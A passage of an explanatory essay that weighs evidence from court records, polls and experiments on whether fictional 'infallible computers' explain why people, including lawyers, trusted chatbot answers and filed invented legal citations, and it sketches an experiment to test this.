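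Better detection must account for some of the increase since 2023, when few judges or opposing lawyers had reason to suspect that a case was invented. Courts now expect lawyers to check, and in the past year have admonished some for missing an opponent's fake citations, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and had it check excerpts from briefs, it caught every nonexistent citation but only 84% of real cases cited for something they did not hold. If errors are shifting toward the kind in Keefe's briefs, the number of decisions could fall without a drop in false statements.

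Distinguishing between these explanations would require a rate, but the database provides only the numerator. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* estimates a rate by comparing 955 American entries with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, which gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells legal software, notes that the real number is almost certainly higher. The denominator is also wrong for this purpose because it includes cases in which nobody used AI. Testing the warnings would require the number of filings people prepared with AI each year and the share of those that contained false citations, including the ones nobody caught.

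Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would make the count of sanctions more complete, but the number of filings that used AI would still be unknown. A better test would be to draw a random sample of filings from each year since 2022, check every citation, and ask the lawyers who signed them whether they used AI and what they expected of it.

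## Surveys and experiments on why people trust a computer's answer

Surveys cover far more people than court records do, and experiments can test where a belief came from. To support the third claim, they would have to show that fictional computers led people to expect that a chatbot would either be right or admit it didn't know.

### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, weighting the sample to represent the country. One question asked what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyzes the raw data, gives these results:

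| What the AI system is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with only 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. People evidently learn little about how a chatbot works by using it, perhaps because a made-up answer looks the same as one from a database.

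So Schwartz's "super search engine" was still a common idea two years after his case. But the question is a little unfair to the people who chose the database, because by August 2025 several chatbots could search the web, and someone who had watched one list its sources had a reason to prefer "looking up" to "guessing". The database answer also differs from the infallible-computer trope, because databases contain mistakes and the survey results in the post don't show what people expect a chatbot to do when it finds nothing.

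On another question, 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" refers to AI making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed it. The question is partly a test of vocabulary, since a person could have caught a chatbot inventing a book and still not know the term.

People express much more distrust when pollsters ask them directly about accuracy. Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) reports interviews with 1,327 American adults between March 20 and 23, three weeks after Schwartz's firm filed its brief. Of these adults, 68% had little or no trust in products like ChatGPT to provide accurate information. That figure should have been far lower if decades of science fiction had convinced the public that computers are always right.

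The third claim is about early users, who were a minority. Only 15% of the people in the Marist sample had a ChatGPT account, and 30% of them had little or no trust in its accuracy. The figures imply that about three quarters of the people without an account had little or no trust in it. Either people who expected accurate answers were more likely to sign up, or using the program made people trust it, and a single poll can't show which. Most early users trusted ChatGPT to some extent, but this doesn't mean they thought it was infallible. The poll offered "a good amount" of trust as an answer, and someone can have a good amount of trust in a newspaper while knowing it makes mistakes.

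Newer evidence suggests that distrustful people avoid chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and 86% of those users searched for information with them. Among people who didn't use chatbots, 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust the information to be accurate, and another 30% called this a minor reason. A survey of users alone would miss these people and make the public look more trusting than it is.

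### What science fiction viewers believe

None of these polls asked about fiction. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) report the best-known survey that did in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. In spring 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, they surveyed 1,222 people in the United States about AI both in reality and in films, television and video games.

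Nader and colleagues found that 42% of people who thought entertainment media depict AI realistically said they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who did not. They describe the first group as nearly four times more likely to say this, but that number is an odds ratio. The percentages make the first group a bit less than three times as likely. The difference was much smaller for the belief that AI could take over the world, at about 24% and 19%.

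The survey didn't measure belief in infallibility. Respondents could choose from ten things that AI might be able to do, including feeling emotion, replacing pets and interpreting speech, but none was about giving correct answers or admitting ignorance. About half chose "think logically and solve problems", the item closest to the trope.

The survey also cannot show that films caused the beliefs. Someone who already thinks that people can fall in love with machines will probably find *Her*, a film about a man who does, more realistic, in which case the belief would explain the opinion of the film. Where people said they got their information is a better measure of influence, but it was only weakly related to their beliefs. People who learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world, although this is one of the most common plots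 in science fiction. They were somewhat more likely to believe that AI could replace jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

More respondents also rated *Star Trek*'s portrayal of AI as unrealistic (47%) than as realistic (37%). *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features the computer HAL, did better, with 44% rating its portrayal as realistic and 35% as unrealistic.

A second survey found more support for AI among people who often watch science fiction, but it doesn't show that science fiction is the cause. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reported that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted to develop AI further, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch the genre. Support was also 12 points higher among people who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa (63%) than among people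 who didn't (51%). These figures aren't adjusted for the many other ways in which people who watch a lot of science fiction differ from other people.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analyzed this survey's data more carefully in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They had questioned 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn, so they could see whose opinions had changed. They controlled for education, income, gender, politics, overall television viewing and several other factors. With these controls, science fiction viewing by itself predicted neither support for AI in March nor a change in support by autumn. On a scale from 0 to 4, each step up in viewing went with a change of 0.02 points, which is smaller than the margin of error. Following technology news did predict growing support.

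The link between viewing and support for AI depended slightly on people's other habits. More viewing went with more support among people who followed a lot of technology news, but with less support among those who often talked about technology. Adding these combinations to the analysis explained less than one percentage point more of the variation in people's opinions. Brewer and colleagues measured whether people wanted to develop, fund or ban AI. Since a person can want to ban a machine because it is always right, or fund one in the hope that it will someday stop making mistakes, these opinions don't show whether people trusted AI's answers.

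In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, their survey also asked 1,936 Americans what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction. The *Terminator* films came up 35 times, HAL or *2001* ten times and *Star Trek* five times. Perhaps people think of the ship's computer in *Star Trek* as a computer and not as AI. Still, those who connected AI with fiction thought mostly of machines that kill people, and hardly ever of the one that answers questions. In February 2026, when the Pew survey asked which type of AI people thought of first, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

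In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), all but eight of the 121 respondents said that science fiction had influenced their views of AI, most of them only slightly to moderately. They responded in January and February 2023, at about the time Schwartz was doing his research. But Santos and colleagues had recruited them through science fiction and AI forums on Reddit and then through their own contacts, and a third of them had doctorates. The question also didn't cover the direction of the influence. One respondent, an engineering student, wrote that fictional portrayals are "rarely helpful in understanding" real AI.

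*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to an experiment on fiction's influence. Before giving their opinions in the March 2020 survey, some people saw pictures of Skynet's logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films. Others saw real voice assistants, real household robots or no picture. The groups were assigned at random, so a difference in their opinions would have been an effect of the pictures.

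The pictures alone had no clear effect, but they mattered a little when combined with a sentence about AI. Support was lowest, at 2.22 out of 4, among people who saw the film villains and read that AI could end humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa and read that AI could improve lives. This is only weak evidence against the third claim, since one look at a robot is very different from years of watching a helpful computer. The experiment, like the surveys, also measured support for AI rather than trust in its answers. It does show that researchers can assign fictional images at random, which a proper test of the claim would require.

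### The *Star Trek* computer as a product goal

Fiction may also have influenced users indirectly, through the people who designed their machines. In 2013 Amit Singhal, who then ran Google's search team, said the company's search engine was destined to become the *Star Trek* computer. Google had reportedly used the code name Majel for a voice assistant, after Majel Barrett, the actress who voiced the ship's computer. Amazon executives, including founder Jeff Bezos, have said the same computer inspired Alexa, the assistant in the company's Echo speakers. Since 2017, owners have been able to set an Echo to respond to the word "Computer".

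Like the ship's computer, a voice assistant reads out a single answer, usually with no discussion of its source, and when it can't match a question to anything, it typically says that it doesn't know. A traditional search engine returns a list of pages and leaves the user to judge them. Millions of people therefore had a machine at home that behaved roughly like science fiction's infallible computers years before they tried a chatbot. By 2020 almost half of the Americans in the University of Delaware survey used a voice assistant.

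The evidence that *Star Trek* influenced these products through their designers consists mostly of statements by executives, and comparing a new product to a beloved television series is good marketing. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to build software that answers questions by voice, so they might have built the same products without the series. The evidence of influence is even weaker for legal research software. When Lexis opened in 1973, its designers didn't need science fiction as a model, because lawyers had been looking up cases in printed indexes for a century.

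Fiction's influence through designers complicates the comparison with other explanations. If Alexa taught somebody to expect correct answers and *Star Trek* inspired Alexa, then both experience and fiction played a part. A survey that asked this person what influenced them would probably record only Alexa.

### Experience with machines that are usually right

Besides fiction, the most obvious possible source of people's trust is years of using search engines. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues tracked the eye movements of college students searching for information. They secretly changed the order of Google's results for some of the students. The students still tended to click on links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant to the question. Those who got the results in reverse order looked at them more carefully but found the right answer less often.

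The students trusted Google's ranking because the top result had usually been the best one, which is different from believing every page Google finds. People may have brought the same habit to chatbots. In a 2023 experiment by Ruiyun Xu and colleagues, people searched with either a ChatGPT-like or a Google-like tool. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites the experiment as showing higher trust in ChatGPT despite its inconsistent answers, but the experiment's own abstract reports similar trust in the two tools and higher ratings for the quality of ChatGPT's information. Similar trust would be expected if people treated the new tool as a kind of search engine.

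Psychologists studied people's habit of trusting computers long before chatbots, mostly in aviation and the military. In a 1999 experiment on automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. These students did worse at monitoring than those without the computer, and they missed events that it failed to report. Some also followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

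In *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task* (2002), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported three experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma each took part in one experiment and could get help from an automated aid or another person. When asked, the students favored the automated aid, but in practice they were more likely to ignore its help than a person's. The researchers explained this by a "perfect automation" schema, in which people who expect a machine to be almost perfect notice every mistake it makes and quickly lose confidence in it. In a 2003 follow-up, students who had seen an aid make errors came to distrust even a reliable one, unless someone explained why it might go wrong.

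A belief in perfect automation sounds much like the infallible-computer trope. People who hold it should start with high trust that falls at the first error they see. A fabricated citation stays invisible until someone looks it up, so a lawyer who never checks would keep the original trust, however often the chatbot was wrong. The belief is a much weaker explanation for the lawyers who repeated the mistake after a judge had caught them, because by then they had seen the chatbot fail and been embarrassed by it.

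In a later study, *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched a program label 14 images as harmless or dangerous. For most of them, it got exactly one image wrong. Their trust depended on how serious the mistake was and whether it came early or late, even though the program's accuracy was the same. The study covered only false alarms, which the participants could see for themselves.

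In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), the media researchers S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim proposed that people use a general rule of thumb, or heuristic, that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. In their experiment, 160 people booked a flight by chatting with an agent presented as either a machine or a human, which asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine. Those who believed strongly in the rule were more willing than those who did not, but only when they thought the agent was a machine.

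This is good evidence that a general belief about machines can affect how people treat a particular one, but it concerns private information. A person may trust a machine with a card number because they believe it won't gossip or steal, and still doubt its answers about airline law.

The machine heuristic and the perfect automation schema are also compatible with an explanation based on fiction. Both describe a belief that people already have when they enter the laboratory, and neither experiment tested where they got it. The belief may have come from experience with calculators and cash machines, or from *Star Trek*. These studies make the second half of the third claim more plausible, since general beliefs about computers influence trust, but they do not establish whether fiction produced those beliefs.

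### Long answers and missing doubt

Other experiments suggest that much of the trust comes from the answer itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 Americans questions along with a language model's answers and explanations. Using only this text, the participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. They could not see the probability that the model itself assigned to the answer.

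Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that ranged widely in difficulty for the models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 got 55% and 50% of their multiple-choice questions right, and a version of GPT-4o got 63% of its trivia questions right. People who read the models' normal explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, for example by sounding doubtful when the model had assigned its answer a low probability, people's estimates were more accurate and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones.

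Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions on their own, and Schwartz was similarly working outside his usual field. People who can't judge whether an answer is right have to rely on how well it is presented, and chatbots usually present their answers very well.

Expressions of doubt have a large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

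| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be chance. People relied on the answer two times out of three even when the phrase was "I would answer it's", which makes no particular claim to certainty.

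In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested the effect of an AI expressing doubt in a more realistic setting. They had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them using an imaginary AI search engine. When its replies began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. *The Decision to Verify* adds that the people with access to the AI checked facts less and did worse than those without it.

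In one respect, people in these experiments behaved as if they believed the trope. They took a confident sentence as a sign that the machine knew the answer, and an admission of doubt as a sign that it did not. But people also judge each other this way, since a colleague who names a case, a court and a page number without hesitation normally has a reason to be sure. None of the three studies attributed identical sentences to a machine and to a person, so they can't show whether the effect has anything to do with computers.

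Fluency is also hard to separate from the other things that make a text persuasive. In an experiment with 900 people and 600 debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was debating. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) overstates this result by citing it as direct evidence that fluent conversation suppresses skepticism. The personal information may explain much of GPT-4's advantage, and people can change their minds about politics because an argument is good.

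### Distrust that does not lead to checking

The polls found a lot of distrust, but people can distrust a computer's answers and still rely on them. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that answers questions about research papers and shows each claim next to the evidence for it. The 26 participants used both this tool and an ordinary version. They reported less trust in the language model when they could see the evidence, but they relied on it about as much with either version. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

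*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a larger study, also from 2026, in which researchers gave 77 people a language model that mixed plausible false information into its answers. They asked the participants to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. Those who relied on the model most skipped over the task instructions, kept returning to the model and copied whole paragraphs. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it. A person who believed that computers are never wrong would have no reason to hesitate.

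Checking an answer can also fail if it relies on another language model. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people look for errors in AI-generated answers with one of three aids: the full source document, a few passages a search tool picked out of it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and did about as well. The explanations also saved time, but people trusted them too much and missed errors, especially in long answers. Schwartz used a crude version of the third method when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

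These results help explain how lawyers could know about invented cases and still file them. Looking up a citation takes effort, and doubt alone may not make someone do it.

### How an experiment could isolate fiction

Bingaman and colleagues varied pictures, and all the other experiments described so far varied the machine, its errors or its wording. To test the third claim, researchers would have to vary the stories and then measure whether people accept false answers.

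Researchers could commission a short television series in several versions with the same characters and plot. In one version, the characters often consult a computer that answers correctly or says it lacks the data. In another, the computer sometimes gives a confident false answer, which a character catches. A third version replaces the computer with a human librarian who is just as reliable, and a fourth has no such source. The researchers would randomly assign viewers to a version and show it over several weeks, since a single exposure is probably too weak.

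Some days later, a seemingly unrelated team would ask the same people to support a short argument with sources from a chatbot. Half of the chatbot's citations would be invented, and people could check them in a searchable database open in another window. The team would record which citations people looked up and which invented ones they used. It would also ask them what the chatbot would do if no suitable source existed. Ordinary surveys could easily add that question.

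If fictional computers create trust, people who watched the reliable computer should accept more invented citations than people who watched the librarian. This comparison matters most because a story about any dependable source might make viewers more trusting. The chatbot could also express doubt to a random half of the participants, so that researchers could directly compare the effect of the stories with the effect of the wording.

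The experiment would need to be large. Suppose each person decides about one invented citation, and half of those who watched the librarian accept it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 390 people per version. To detect an increase to 55%, they would need about 1,560 per version, or more than 6,000 for all four. Having each person make several decisions would reduce these numbers somewhat.

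Even then, a few weeks of watching television can't reproduce the effect of growing up with it. Nearly all participants would already have seen fictional computers, and most would have heard that chatbots make things up, so a small effect today would not rule out a larger one in 2022. Researchers might get closer to lifelong exposure by comparing people who grew up in places where *Star Trek* began to air in different years, provided those places were otherwise similar in relevant ways. But they could only measure trust today, since nobody asked the first users of ChatGPT in late 2022 what they thought it would do when it had no answer.
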